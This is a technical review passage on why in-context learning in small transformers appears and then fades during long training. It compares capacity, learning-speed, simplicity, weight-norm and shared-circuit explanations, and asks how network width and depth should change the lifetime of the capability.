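# Varying network width and depth to test whether transient capabilities fade for lack of capacity

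## Capabilities that appear and then fade during training

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are on the training data. Abilities emerge along the way, including some that nobody set out to train. A transient capability is one that later declines even though the training loss continues to fall. Developers have mostly assumed that an ability, once it appears, lasts as long as the loss keeps falling.

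The best-known case is in-context learning (ICL), in which a model solves a task from examples in the input, with no change to its weights. In in-weights learning (IWL), the model instead relies on associations stored in its weights during training. *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers* (Singh, 2025) gives an example of each. A language model uses IWL when it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". It uses ICL when it reads a few sentences labeled "bar" for positive and "foo" for negative, then labels the next sentence the same way, since it can only have learned what those labels mean from the input. OpenAI researchers reported ICL in GPT-3 in 2020, though they had not specifically trained the model for it.

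Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run often overtrain it, meaning that they train it on far more data than would make the best use of their computing budget, because the loss keeps improving. If in-context learning (ICL) can fade while the loss improves, they may lose it without noticing. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, showed that ICL can fade this way in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their experiment is the standard example, and it led to the question of whether network size affects the fading.

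### A task with two ways to the right answer

The training data come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each character is a class, and each drawing is an exemplar of that class. Each class has a numeric label that stays the same throughout training.

One training sequence holds eight image-label pairs, the context, followed by a ninth image without a label, the query. The network has to output the query's label, and the loss depends on that answer alone. To build a sequence, the experimenters choose a class for the query, say character X with label 23, and put three labelled drawings of X into the context. Three pairs from a second class act as distractors, so that the network cannot succeed just by repeating the commonest label. Two more classes supply one pair each. With the pairs in random order, a sequence might run:

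Q 51, X 23, M 8, Q 51, X 23, T 140, X 23, Q 51, X ?

The network can get 23 in two ways. It can match the query to the earlier drawings of X and copy the label next to them, which is ICL. Or it can ignore the context and recall the label from its weights, since X has gone with 23 in every training sequence, which is IWL. Both methods give the right answer on every training sequence, so training accuracy does not distinguish them. Singh and colleagues therefore tested the network on sequences where only one method works.

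In this design, the context always contains an example of the query's class. Researchers call such sequences bursty, because a rare word tends to appear several times in one document and then not again for a long while. Experiments led by Stephanie Chan in 2022 also included sequences whose context held no example of the query's class. In-context learning (ICL) is useless on those, so an eventual shift to in-weights learning (IWL) was unsurprising. In the 2023 version, copying from context would solve every training sequence, so the task never requires the network to stop using ICL.

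Second, the network cannot store whole sequences. Singh and colleagues count about 1.87 × 10<sup>27</sup> possible sequences, and a full run of 50 million steps with 32 sequences each covers only 1.6 billion (the paper gives 640 million, apparently a multiplication error). IWL has to store much less, namely which of 1,600 labels belongs to each character, across 20 drawings of each.

### The default run

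Singh and colleagues vary one setting at a time from a single baseline.

| Setting | Default value |
|---|---|
| Layers | 12 |
| Embedding width | 64 |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 |
| Classes | 1,600, with 20 exemplars each |
| Optimizer | Adam (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999) |
| Learning rate | linear rise to 0.0003 at step 4,000, then inverse square-root decay |
| Batch size | 32 sequences |
| Length | up to 50 million steps |
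| Random seeds | 2 |
| L2 penalty on the weights | none |

Adam is a common variant of gradient descent, and an L2 penalty is a term in the loss that grows with the squared size of the weights. A small image network, trained with the transformer, converts each drawing into a vector of the right width before the first layer.

The 2022 experiments stopped after 500,000 steps, when ICL accuracy on fully bursty data was still rising and the ability looked permanent. The 2023 runs used the same setting but trained for up to a hundred times longer. With both seeds, ICL accuracy peaked and then declined until the ability had largely disappeared. Meanwhile, accuracy on the IWL test rose slowly, and the training loss kept falling throughout.

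The loss could keep falling after the network reached 100% accuracy on the training sequences because cross-entropy depends on how much probability the network gives the correct label. A network that moves from 99% to 99.9% on the right answer has a lower loss and the same accuracy. Late in training, then, the loss falls because the network becomes more confident. Singh and colleagues suspect that this favors in-weights learning (IWL), because two different drawings of a character never match exactly, while training can keep increasing the network's confidence in a stored label. They did not test this conjecture in that paper.

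To compare one run with another they mark three features on the curve of ICL accuracy against training steps:

- Peak height is the highest accuracy that the curve reaches.
- Peak onset is the training step at which the curve gets there.
- Decay slope is how steeply accuracy falls afterwards.

They read these off plotted curves and give no formula for them. That is enough to show that ICL appears and then fades, but it is a weaker basis for saying that one network keeps ICL longer than another, especially with two seeds per setting, because a curve can peak higher and also start to fall sooner.

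### Beyond handwritten characters

To test whether the fading was specific to Omniglot, Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with word vectors from LLaMA, Meta's family of language models. They built eight such datasets, grouping similar tokens into 3,200 classes of five. ICL was harder to produce with these datasets, and with one random initialization it never appeared. Wherever it did appear, it later faded, and faster than with the drawings. The labels were still arbitrary numbers, so the task is some way from real language.

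*Dual Process Learning* (2024) found a capability that fades in language models trained on ordinary text. It studied the MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models that differ in their random seeds. Early in training, these models could identify the part of speech of a token with a random, meaningless embedding from the surrounding words alone. This ability peaked and then decayed, and the models came to rely more on a word's identity than on where it appeared. According to Singh, other groups have also found in-context learning fading in modular arithmetic.

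The 2023 description of what replaces ICL needs a correction. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) simplified the experiment to a two-layer transformer without feed-forward blocks, with only two image-label pairs in the context. ICL again rose and fell. But when the context contained neither the query's character nor its label, the final network did barely better than chance, so it was not simply recalling labels. It needed the correct label to appear somewhere in the context, next to any image, and then used stored associations to pick that label out. This hybrid is called context-constrained in-weights learning (IWL). The 2023 networks probably did something similar, since Singh and colleagues noticed that IWL accuracy rose sooner when they included the correct label in the context. A low score on a pure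 IWL test therefore does not mean that the network still relies on ICL.

### The parts of a transformer that can grow

"A larger network" can mean several things, and they do not all give the two solutions more room in the same place.

A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the sequence, here one for each image and each label. This vector is the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and the feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then processes each position separately. If *h* stands for the stream, a layer carries out two updates:

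*h* ← *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h* ← *h* + MLP(*h*)

Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so its output has to share the same dimensions with the outputs of all the other layers. This makes the residual stream the natural place to look for a shortage of capacity.

Embedding width, *d*, is the number of dimensions of the residual stream, 64 in the default run. MLP width, *m*, is the number of hidden units in the feed-forward part of a layer. The MLP expands the stream's vector to *m* numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to *d* numbers. Designers commonly set *m* to four times *d*, or 256 here. Depth, *L*, is the number of transformer layers. Attention heads are the separate units within an attention block, and in the usual design they divide the *d* dimensions among themselves. With 64 dimensions and 8 heads, each head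 works with 8 dimensions, so adding heads without increasing *d* gives each head fewer dimensions and leaves the total unchanged.

Leaving aside small terms, a layer has 4*d*² weights in its attention block and 2*dm* in its MLP, so the stack as a whole has about

*L* × (4*d*² + 2*dm*)

weights. For the default run that comes to roughly 590,000, two thirds of them in the MLPs. Doubling the depth doubles the total. Doubling the MLP width alone raises it by two thirds. Doubling the embedding width while keeping *m* = 4*d* quadruples it, and widens the MLPs and the attention heads at the same time.

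The three changes also affect ICL and IWL differently. Extra layers add attention heads and MLPs, but these still have to pass information through a stream of 64 dimensions. A wider MLP adds hidden units without changing the stream. This might favour IWL, because several earlier studies locate stored facts mainly in the MLPs. ICL seems to depend chiefly on attention. In its best-understood mechanism, the induction circuit, a head in one layer writes information about the preceding image into each label's stream. A head in a later layer then finds the label whose preceding image matches the query and copies that label to the output. The circuit needs two layers and the default network has twelve, so a shortage of layers seems unlikely to be why ICL disappears. However, the information about the preceding image does take up space in the stream, alongside whatever IWL writes there.

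### Does a larger network keep the early solution longer?

In the 2023 experiments by Singh and colleagues, in-context learning (ICL) faded more gently in networks with wider embeddings, while depth made no consistent difference. They suggested from this that ICL and in-weights learning (IWL) compete for room in the residual stream. Other researchers attribute the fading to learning speeds or to pressure toward small weights. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) attributes it to a tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity that shifts during training. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) found the same rise and fall in kernel machines, which are simpler learners with fixed features and no circuits that could compete for room.

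If in-context learning (ICL) fades for lack of capacity, adding the right kind of capacity should make it last longer. If a network enlarged in that way loses ICL just as fast, that is evidence for one of the other explanations. The answer also affects what to expect of large language models, since the smallest of the first LLaMA models has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, compared with 64 in the default run. That extra width may protect abilities like ICL, but if it doesn't, long enough training could erode them there too.

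## What each explanation predicts when the network grows

Some rival explanations also predict that a larger network will keep in-context learning (ICL) for longer, so this result alone would not favor the capacity explanation over them. The quantity to compare is the lifetime of the transient solution, which is the number of training steps from its emergence to the crossover time. The crossover time is the step at which the later solution begins to dominate the network's output. Changing the network's size can alter the lifetime by shifting the emergence, the crossover, or both.

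### Limited room, read two ways

According to the capacity-competition explanation, the early solution fades because a later one takes over the limited network capacity they share. Singh and colleagues (2023) took this to be the capacity of the residual stream.

A rough calculation, which is not theirs, shows how much a wider stream should help. Suppose each solution writes signals into the stream along random directions. Two random directions in *d* dimensions overlap by about 1/√*d*, which is 0.125 at the default width of 64 and 0.0625 at a width of 256. If in-weights learning (IWL) has *k* signals active at one position, each as strong as the ICL signal, their combined interference is about √(*k*/*d*) of that signal. ICL breaks down when the interference passes some tolerance *q*, which happens when *k* reaches *q*²*d*. If training adds signals at a steady rate of *r* per step, the lifetime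 is about

*q*²*d* / *r*

and doubling the embedding width doubles it. IWL may also need only a limited number of signals in total. In that case a wide enough stream never becomes crowded, and ICL should last for good.

The weak point in this calculation is *r*, which may also change with width. If a wider stream also lets the network store associations twice as fast, the doubling cancels out and the lifetime stays the same, even though the two solutions do compete for room. Competition alone also doesn't explain why IWL wins. Singh and colleagues assume that training favours IWL in the long run, and competition then explains why ICL disappears instead of remaining alongside IWL.

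If the two solutions compete for space in the residual stream, widening the feed-forward block (MLP) should do little, because it doesn't enlarge the stream, and adding layers might crowd the stream further. But if they compete for attention heads instead, adding layers should make the transient capability last longer. This explanation will fit almost any result unless the tester specifies beforehand which resource the solutions compete for.

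Limited capacity can also lead to the opposite prediction. When the training set contains a finite number of tasks, the memorizing predictor (the best predictor for only the tasks seen in training) has a lower training loss than the generalizing predictor (the best for the full family of tasks). A network too small to store the training set can't reach the memorizing predictor, so it stays with the generalizing one. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, describe this memorization bottleneck as the naive explanation for why networks generalize when they train on many tasks, and they argue against it for their own network. If the bottleneck is what preserves ICL, enlarging the network removes that protection, and ICL that would have lasted indefinitely eventually fades.

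*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) reported a pattern that a bottleneck would produce. As the number of training tasks grew, transformers went from memorizing tasks, to identifying which known task they faced, to learning new tasks. This last stage required both diverse tasks and a large enough model, and the size of the network's working memory was the best predictor of how well it learned. A very small network may therefore fail to memorize the training set or to acquire in-context learning, leaving no transient capability to measure.

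Both explanations could be right at different network sizes. A small network would keep ICL because it can't memorize, a medium one would memorize and lose ICL, and a very wide one would have room for both. The lifetime of ICL would then fall and rise again as the network grows, so an experiment with only two sizes could find either trend.

### Learning speeds

Under the kinetic account, relative learning speeds decide which solution dominates and when, rather than lack of capacity. Nguyen and Reddy developed this account for a one-layer transformer with a three-layer MLP. Their training set holds *K* random vectors, each labeled +1 or −1. Each sequence contains 100 of these item-label pairs, followed by a target item that always also appears among the pairs. As in the Omniglot task, either ICL or IWL gives the right answer.

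They then replaced the transformer with a simpler model in which the two solutions are separate parts. The MLP looks only at the target and produces a score φ in favour of the correct label. Attention finds the matching item in the context and, once ICL is established, adds a score *w*, which measures the strength of ICL. The network's probability for the correct label is 1/(1 + e<sup>−(φ+*w*)</sup>), so its loss on that item is log(1 + e<sup>−(φ+*w*)</sup>). When the network is already confident, this is close to e<sup>−φ</sup>e<sup>−*w*</sup>. Averaging over the training items and adding an L2 penalty on *w* gives the late loss:

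loss ≈ *c*₃e<sup>−*w*</sup> + λ*w*²/2

Here *c*₃ is the average of e<sup>−φ</sup>, which is the part of the training set that the MLP has not yet memorized. It starts near 1 and shrinks as φ grows. The penalty's strength is λ. Gradient descent changes *w* at the rate

d*w*/d*t* = *c*₃e<sup>−*w*</sup> − λ*w*

The first term strengthens ICL as long as there is error left to remove, and the second wears it down. They balance when *w*e<sup>*w*</sup> = *c*₃/λ. The function that solves this kind of equation is the Lambert function *W*, so

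*w* = *W*(*c*₃/λ)

Nguyen and Reddy used λ = 0.001 to produce fading in a reasonable number of steps. With this value, the strength of ICL falls as follows.

| Unmemorized remainder *c*₃ | *c*₃/λ | ICL strength *w* | Probability of the correct label from attention alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.25 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 3.39 | 96.7% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.75 | 85.1% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.57 | 63.8% |
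| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 52.3% |

So ICL fades once *c*₃ falls to about the size of λ. The MLP reduces the loss until the remaining error is too small to sustain *w* against the penalty. The two parts have separate weights and their scores are added, so this fading does not depend on a shortage of capacity. Without the penalty, *w* keeps growing ever more slowly and ICL never fades.

In the same equations, the fade takes a long time because training improves the MLP in proportion to the remaining error, and strong ICL has already removed most of that error. At *w* = 5.25 the factor e<sup>−*w*</sup> is about 1/190, so memorization is very slow.

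To get a lifetime out of this, assume that attention adjusts much faster than the MLP memorizes, so that *w* always sits at its balance point. The rate at which *c*₃ shrinks then depends only on *c*₃ itself, through some function *G*. If widening the network multiplies the speed of memorization by *s*,

d*c*₃/d*t* = −*s* × *G*(*c*₃)

and the time that *c*₃ takes to fall from 1 to any later value is 1/*s* times what it was before. A network that memorizes four times as fast loses ICL in a quarter of the steps.

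We can estimate the timing with one more simplification, which Nguyen and Reddy do not make. We assume that every item has the same score φ, rising at a rate of *s*κe<sup>−φ</sup>e<sup>−*w*</sup>, where κ is the MLP's basic learning speed. With λ = 0.001, the MLP's score overtakes that of attention when *c*₃ is about 0.054 and both scores are about 2.9. This crossover comes after roughly 740/(*s*κ) units of time, but *c*₃ reaches λ only after about 3,800/(*s*κ). The network therefore relies mainly on memory long before ICL has gone. Raising λ tenfold cuts the time to crossover to about a tenth. In their one-layer transformer, Nguyen and Reddy likewise found that a stronger penalty on the attention layer made ICL fade sooner. When the penalty was too strong, ICL never formed, and when it was too weak, the runs ended before any fading.

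The kinetic account therefore allows ICL to fade on different schedules in different networks. If a wider MLP memorizes faster, the lifetime should shrink. If the experimenter lowers the learning rate for wider networks and memorization slows down, the lifetime should grow, which would look like relief from competition. A wider embedding could also speed up attention and memorization equally. Emergence and crossover would then both come sooner, but the ratio of their times would stay the same.

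The 1/*s* rule breaks down when memorization is fast. If the MLP memorizes the training set first, ICL never forms. If memorization is somewhat slower but still too fast for the penalty on *w* to keep up, the fade takes about as long as the penalty needs to pull *w* down. Nguyen and Reddy claim only that speeds decide the outcome in their network, whose MLP had the capacity to memorize its training sets. They leave open that capacity matters elsewhere, and their single-layer model makes no prediction about depth.

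### Simple solutions first

Other explanations attribute the fade to the order in which networks learn simple and complicated functions. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, model a transformer's output as a mixture of a generalizing and a memorizing predictor. The mixture starts near the generalizing predictor because that one is simpler, then shifts toward the memorizing predictor as evidence accumulates that it fits better. When they trained transformers with wider MLPs, memorization took over more readily, and their model reproduced this with a smaller penalty on complexity. This suggests that the capability lasts for less time in wider networks, consistent with the bottleneck and faster-MLP explanations. But they estimated the penalty from the trained networks, so they measured the direction of the effect rather than deriving it.

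Turnbull and Simon argue that ICL on unseen rules is an unfinished stage of memorization, not a separate solution. They study a task in which each sequence comes from a linear rule with random coefficients. They find that a kernel machine learns the memorizing predictor piece by piece, from simple polynomial terms to complicated ones, and that the first few terms happen to be close to the generalizing predictor. In their theory, how long this stage lasts depends on the amount of data and the statistics of the training rules, and no quantity corresponds to network width.

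They also tested the idea on 12-layer transformers, each trained on 256 rules. For one training set, they adjusted the rules to remove their kurtosis, a measure of how far a distribution's tails depart from those of a bell curve. Transformers trained on the adjusted rules kept generalizing for the whole run, while those trained on ordinary random rules went on to memorize. Both groups had the same network size and number of rules to store, so a lack of capacity does not easily explain the difference, at least in this task.

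### Small weights

The norm-based account holds that pressure toward small weights determines which solution survives. An L2 penalty favours the solution that requires the smaller norm, meaning the sum of the squared weights.

The simplest case is a two-layer linear network with one input, one output and *m* hidden units. Unit *j* multiplies its input by *a<sub>j</sub>* and its output by *b<sub>j</sub>*, so the network multiplies by the sum of the products *a<sub>j</sub>b<sub>j</sub>*. This sum is the strength *c* of the map, assumed here to be positive. Since *a*² + *b*² is never less than 2*ab*, the squared norm of the weights can't be less than 2*c*. A single unit reaches this minimum with both weights equal to √*c*, and so do *m* units with all weights equal to √(*c*/*m*). For a strength of 9, one unit with weights of 3 and 3 has a squared norm of 18, and so do nine units with weights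 of 1 and 1. A wider network can therefore spread the same minimum squared norm over more weights.

With *L* layers in a chain, the most by which each layer can stretch a signal has to multiply to at least *c*. A layer's squared weights add up to at least the square of its stretch, and a sum of *L* squares with a fixed product is smallest when they are all equal. The minimum is therefore

*L* × *c*<sup>2/*L*</sup>

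at any width. Depth makes a real difference to a strong map. At a strength of 100 the minimum is 200 for two layers, 40 for four and about 26 for twelve. For a strength of 4 it is 8 for two layers or four, and about 15 for a chain of twelve, although a transformer's residual stream lets a signal skip layers, so a weak map can keep to a few layers and avoid the extra cost.

If ICL and IWL need maps of different strength, a deeper network narrows the gap between their penalties and weakens whatever protection the penalty gives the less penalized one. Most of this change happens at small depths. For a map of strength 100, the minimum penalty stops falling at about nine layers, so going from 12 layers to 18 should change little. Width should change nothing, provided the layers are wide enough to represent both solutions. A 64-dimensional stream that has to carry associations for 1,600 characters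 may be too narrow, and in that case the capacity limits in the capacity accounts would also apply under the norm-based account.

The main evidence that norms play a role comes from Singh and colleagues (2023), who applied an L2 penalty to the whole network and increased its strength in steps. As the penalty grew, ICL faded more slowly and eventually did not fade at all within their runs, while IWL rose and then fell. With penalties above 0.0001, ICL faded again and IWL never developed, which they attributed to over-regularization. They concluded that ICL is the lower-norm solution.

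This seems to contradict the kinetic model, in which a penalty on attention makes ICL fade. Much of the disagreement disappears once we consider which weights are penalized. Singh and colleagues also penalized one part of the network at a time. ICL still faded when they penalized only the attention layers, but it held up better when they penalized only the MLPs or only the network that encodes the images. Nguyen and Reddy saw fading when they penalized attention more heavily than the MLP. In both cases, ICL benefits from a penalty on the weights that store associations but not from one on attention.

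The default run of 2023 remains unexplained. ICL faded in it without any penalty, which Nguyen and Reddy's model rules out. They suggest that a single penalty on a whole transformer has complicated effects on its parts, but that doesn't cover a run with no penalty. A norm-based account can't explain the run either, unless the optimizer itself pushes the weights toward small values. The norm result is better evidence for how to keep ICL than for why it fades.

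### When the two strategies share parts

In 2025 Singh and colleagues examined the internals of a two-layer transformer and found that ICL overlaps with the late strategy, context-constrained IWL. The accounts so far treat the early and late solutions as separate, whether they compete, race or differ in the resources they require. The network had a 64-dimensional residual stream and eight heads per layer, and was trained on 12,800 character classes.

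In both strategies, heads in layer 2 attend from the query to a label and copy that label to the output. The strategies differ in layer 1, where ICL uses heads that attend from each label to the image before it, as in the induction circuit. Under the late strategy, layer-1 heads attend from each label to itself, and layer 2 uses stored associations to match the query to the label directly.

Singh and colleagues confirmed this by swapping weights between stages of training. When they put the final layer 2 into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved almost exactly as they had originally, including the rise and fall of ICL, except early in training. When they instead fixed the embedding and layer 1 at a given checkpoint, the behaviour stayed as it was at that point. So the switch happens in layer 1, and layer 2 serves both strategies.

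Sharing parts of the network between the strategies also helps ICL appear. On sequences whose labels were reshuffled every time, where only ICL works, the network got stuck for a long time. It learned ICL quickly when its layer 2 came from a network that had already learned the late strategy. A larger network that gave each strategy its own parts might therefore learn ICL later, or not at all. A delay would change ICL's lifetime by moving its start.

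They summed this up in a toy model with four vectors. The vectors *b* and *c* stand for the shared layer 2, *a* for the layer-1 part of ICL, and *d* for the layer-1 part of the late strategy. The loss is

(ICL error + μ) × (late-strategy error) + α‖*a*‖²‖*d*‖²

where μ makes the late strategy slightly better in the long run and α sets how strongly the two layer-1 parts conflict. Once the network has learned *d*, the late-strategy error is close to zero and so is the first term. The only force left on *a* is the conflict term, which shrinks *a* at a rate proportional to α. Halving α doubles the time ICL takes to wear away, and with α at zero it would never wear away.

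The shared-parts account makes the same prediction as simple competition if extra room lowers α. Whether extra room does so depends on where the two strategies conflict. They may conflict over what layer 2 reads from each label's position. A layer-2 head has only 8 dimensions for this, and it has to pick up either the preceding image or the label itself. If that is the bottleneck, widening the embedding without adding heads should help, and adding heads at the same width should not. The number of layer-1 heads doesn't seem to be the limit. Three of the eight contributed most to ICL, and when Singh and colleagues disabled those three throughout training, ICL still emerged, a little later, and faded somewhat more slowly.

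Extra capacity could also shorten ICL's lifetime. The eight layer-2 heads appear to store overlapping associations for all 12,800 classes. Singh and colleagues found that sharpening one head's attention improved that head's performance in isolation but often made the whole network worse, though they call this evidence preliminary. Wider heads might reduce this overlap and let the late strategy form sooner. They also found that a network that had already fully learned the late strategy did not acquire ICL when it switched to ordinary training data.

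Limited capacity also cannot explain the fade without μ, the late strategy's small advantage. To remove that advantage, Singh and colleagues made the matching image in the context identical to the query, so ICL no longer had to match two different drawings. With no increase in network size, ICL then lasted to the end of training in the two-layer network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network with MLPs. On ordinary data, the 12-layer network lost ICL much more slowly than the two-layer one, but their sequence lengths also differed, so size may not be the reason.

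### Predictions by dimension

The table gives the predicted change in lifetime when one dimension grows and the others stay fixed. Each refutation holds only if the experimenter has checked how fast each network learns.

| Account | Wider embedding | Wider MLP | More layers | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition for the residual stream | Longer, with no fade above some width | Little change | No gain, perhaps shorter | The lifetime stays flat or shrinks as the embedding widens, although storage is no faster |
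| Memorization bottleneck | Shorter | Shorter | Shorter | Networks too small to store the training set lose ICL anyway |
| Kinetic | Divided by the factor by which memorization speeds up | The same rule | Not derived | The lifetime changes with size while the learning speeds of both solutions stay the same |
| Fit against simplicity | Not derived | Shorter, from fits to trained networks | Not derived | Wider MLPs keep ICL longer at the same speed of learning |
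| Norm-based | No change once both solutions fit | No change once both solutions fit | May change, then levels off | The lifetime keeps changing with width in networks that easily fit both solutions |
| Shared parts | Longer if the extra dimensions separate the strategies, shorter if the late strategy forms sooner | Not derived, since the network studied has no MLPs | Either direction | ICL fades just as fast when the two strategies use separate heads |

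## Testing whether the network is short of capacity

Most of these predictions depend on whether the network is short of capacity, a term researchers use in at least three ways. It can mean the amount of information the weights can store, the number of separate signals the residual stream can carry at one position, or the size of the training set the network memorizes in a realistic run. A network can have plenty of storage and still have a crowded residual stream. Researchers who vary network size should therefore specify which limit the larger network relaxes and check whether the smaller network was near it.

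### How many bits the default network has to store

The default network of the 2023 Omniglot experiments, with its 32,000 drawings of 1,600 characters, makes a convenient worked case. Picking one label out of 1,600 takes log₂ 1,600, about 10.6 bits. If the drawings of a character had nothing in common, the network would have to store a label for every drawing separately, and in-weights learning (IWL) would need

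32,000 × 10.64 ≈ 340,000 bits.

This is an upper limit because drawings of the same character look alike, and a network that recognizes the character needs only one label for all 20 of them. Storing one label per character takes about 17,000 bits, plus whatever recognition requires.

By comparison, the network has roughly 590,000 weights, assuming 256 hidden units in each MLP. Anyone repeating the calculation should check that width in the code, because with 128 units the total drops to about 393,000. Both counts leave out the image network and the input and output layers, which can also store associations.

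*On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) gives a theoretical ceiling on how many bits a network can store by multiplying the number of parameters by the largest number of bits that any single parameter needs. For 590,000 weights in 32-bit precision, the ceiling is about 19 million bits, but trained networks store far less.

To measure how much networks store in practice, researchers train them on data with no pattern, which can only be memorized. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters on uniformly random data. The amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar procedure with random labels and much smaller transformers, the smallest of which stored fewer than 5,000 bits. Across six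 widths, storage grew by 0.78 bits per parameter, or 0.83 if the fitted line is forced through the origin. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter by Allen-Zhu and Li, who used synthetic facts.

| Estimate | What the networks memorized | Bits per weight | Storage in 590,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | About 460,000 bits |
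| Allen-Zhu and Li | Synthetic facts | 2 | About 1.2 million bits |
| Morris and colleagues | Uniformly random data | 3.6 | About 2.1 million bits |

Even the lowest estimate gives the default network about a third more storage than the 340,000 bits it would need at most. The margin disappears if the MLPs have only 128 hidden units, since 393,000 weights at 0.78 bits each hold about 309,000 bits. But a network would need the full 340,000 bits only if it learned nothing about what the drawings of a character have in common. The network also had plenty of time to fill its storage, because each drawing serves as the query about 50,000 times in a run of 50 million steps.

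Morris and colleagues also found that when the data exceeded their models' storage, the models memorized until their capacity was full and then memorized less as they began to generalize, as the memorization bottleneck predicts. The default Omniglot network instead lost in-context learning (ICL) to a strategy that relies on stored associations, so it evidently had room for them.

### How many directions fit in the residual stream

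A stream of 64 dimensions has at most 64 mutually perpendicular directions, and the network has 1,600 characters to represent. Their directions must therefore overlap. For *n* unit vectors in *d* dimensions, with *n* larger than *d*, the average squared overlap cannot be less than

(*n* − *d*) / (*d*(*n* − 1)),

a result known as the Welch bound. With 1,600 vectors in 64 dimensions, this gives a typical overlap of at least 0.122. That is barely below the 0.125 for random directions, so training can hardly improve on chance, at least on average. At a width of 256 the minimum is 0.057, compared with 0.063 for random directions.

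This overlap does little harm as long as the stream carries one signal at a time. Suppose the stream holds only a unit vector for the query's label, and the output layer scores each label by the dot product of the stream with that label's direction. The right label scores 1, and the wrong labels score about 0.125 above or below zero. The highest of the 1,599 wrong scores is typically around 3.4 times as large, or 0.43, which is still well below 1.

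Interference grows with the square root of the number of signals, as in the earlier estimate of ICL's lifetime, so with *k* signals at the position the highest wrong score is about 0.43√*k*. This score reaches 1 when *k* is between 5 and 6, and above that the output layer will often pick a wrong label. At a width of 256, the stream can carry about 22 signals before this happens. So even if the weights have room for all 1,600 labels, the output layer may pick the wrong one once ICL and IWL both write to the stream.

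These numbers are only a guide, because a trained network can give well-separated directions to signals that often occur together, and its MLPs can filter out weak interference. The calculation still gives a way to separate the two kinds of capacity, since widening only the MLPs adds storage without enlarging the stream. If ICL lasts just as long in the widened network, a shortage of storage probably wasn't the problem, provided the two networks learn at similar speeds.

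### Training the memorizing part alone

Counting bits shows what a network might store, but gradient descent may not get there. A more direct check is to give the memorizing part of the network nothing else to do and see whether it succeeds. Nguyen and Reddy did this with the MLP from their one-layer transformer. They trained it separately on the *K* labeled items and tracked *c*₁, the average probability that the MLP gave to the wrong label. This starts near one half and falls as the MLP memorizes. They then integrated it over training time:

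*I<sub>K</sub>*(*t*) = 2 ∫₀<sup>*t*</sup> *c*₁(*t*′) d*t*′

If the MLP is too small for *K* items, *c*₁ settles above zero and the integral grows without bound. Nguyen and Reddy call such a network capacity-constrained. If *c*₁ falls quickly enough, the integral approaches a finite limit *I<sub>K</sub>*(∞), which they interpret as the time the MLP takes to memorize the data.

The integral is useful because, in their theory, attention learns ICL at a rate proportional to *c*₁. Once the MLP has memorized the items there is no error left to learn from. ICL therefore emerges only if the integral reaches a fixed amount, roughly

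*N*√(2π) e<sup>−β₀</sup>

where *N* is the number of item-label pairs in the context and β₀ is the initial strength of the attention head's matching. For *N* = 100 and β₀ = 0 this is about 250, in units of time that match training steps only up to a constant factor. A capacity-constrained network always reaches this amount eventually. A network that can memorize everything reaches it only when there are enough items to make memorization slow.

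For *K* between 500 and 50,000 the integral stayed finite, so by this criterion the MLP was not short of capacity. Its limit grew as *K*<sup>0.7</sup>, so ten times as many items took about five times as long to memorize. In the full one-layer transformer, ICL replaced memorization at a diversity threshold of about 10,000 items, well within the range where the MLP had enough capacity. A count of bits also suggests that capacity was sufficient, since 10,000 binary labels are 10,000 bits and a three-layer MLP with 512 hidden units has about 300,000 weights.

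Nguyen and Reddy also tested the theory by varying the context length, *N*. Combining the two formulas above gives a diversity threshold that grows as *N*<sup>1/0.7</sup>, or *N*<sup>1.43</sup>, and the measured exponent was 1.41. Doubling the context therefore raised the threshold by a factor of about 2.7, although the MLP stayed the same size. If the MLP's storage set the threshold, it should not have moved, so this result is stronger evidence for the kinetic account than the finite integral is.

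The criterion has some weaknesses as a general test of capacity. Training is always finite, so judging whether the integral converges requires extrapolation. If *c*₁ falls as slowly as 1/*t*, the network eventually memorizes every item, but the integral still diverges, so the criterion would classify the network as capacity-constrained. The integral also diverges when item frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1 or less, because rare items that the network has not memorized dominate the loss. The evidence is incomplete for the largest datasets, since the appendix reports near-perfect memorization only up to 10,000 items.

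Nguyen and Reddy write that whether a network is limited by capacity or by speed depends on its architecture, and that capacity may matter in other settings. Their check covers an MLP on its own, so it can't detect competition for a residual stream. The nearest equivalent for the Omniglot network would be to train the whole transformer on sequences whose context never contains the query's character. This would show whether the network can store the labels, but not whether it can store them and keep ICL as well.

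### Two boundaries in one network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence that speed and capacity both matter, at different levels of task diversity. Their tasks are Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Before training, they drew *K* random tables of transition probabilities, each defining a chain with 10 states. They generated every training sequence from one of these tables and trained a transformer to predict each next state in sequences of up to 256 states.

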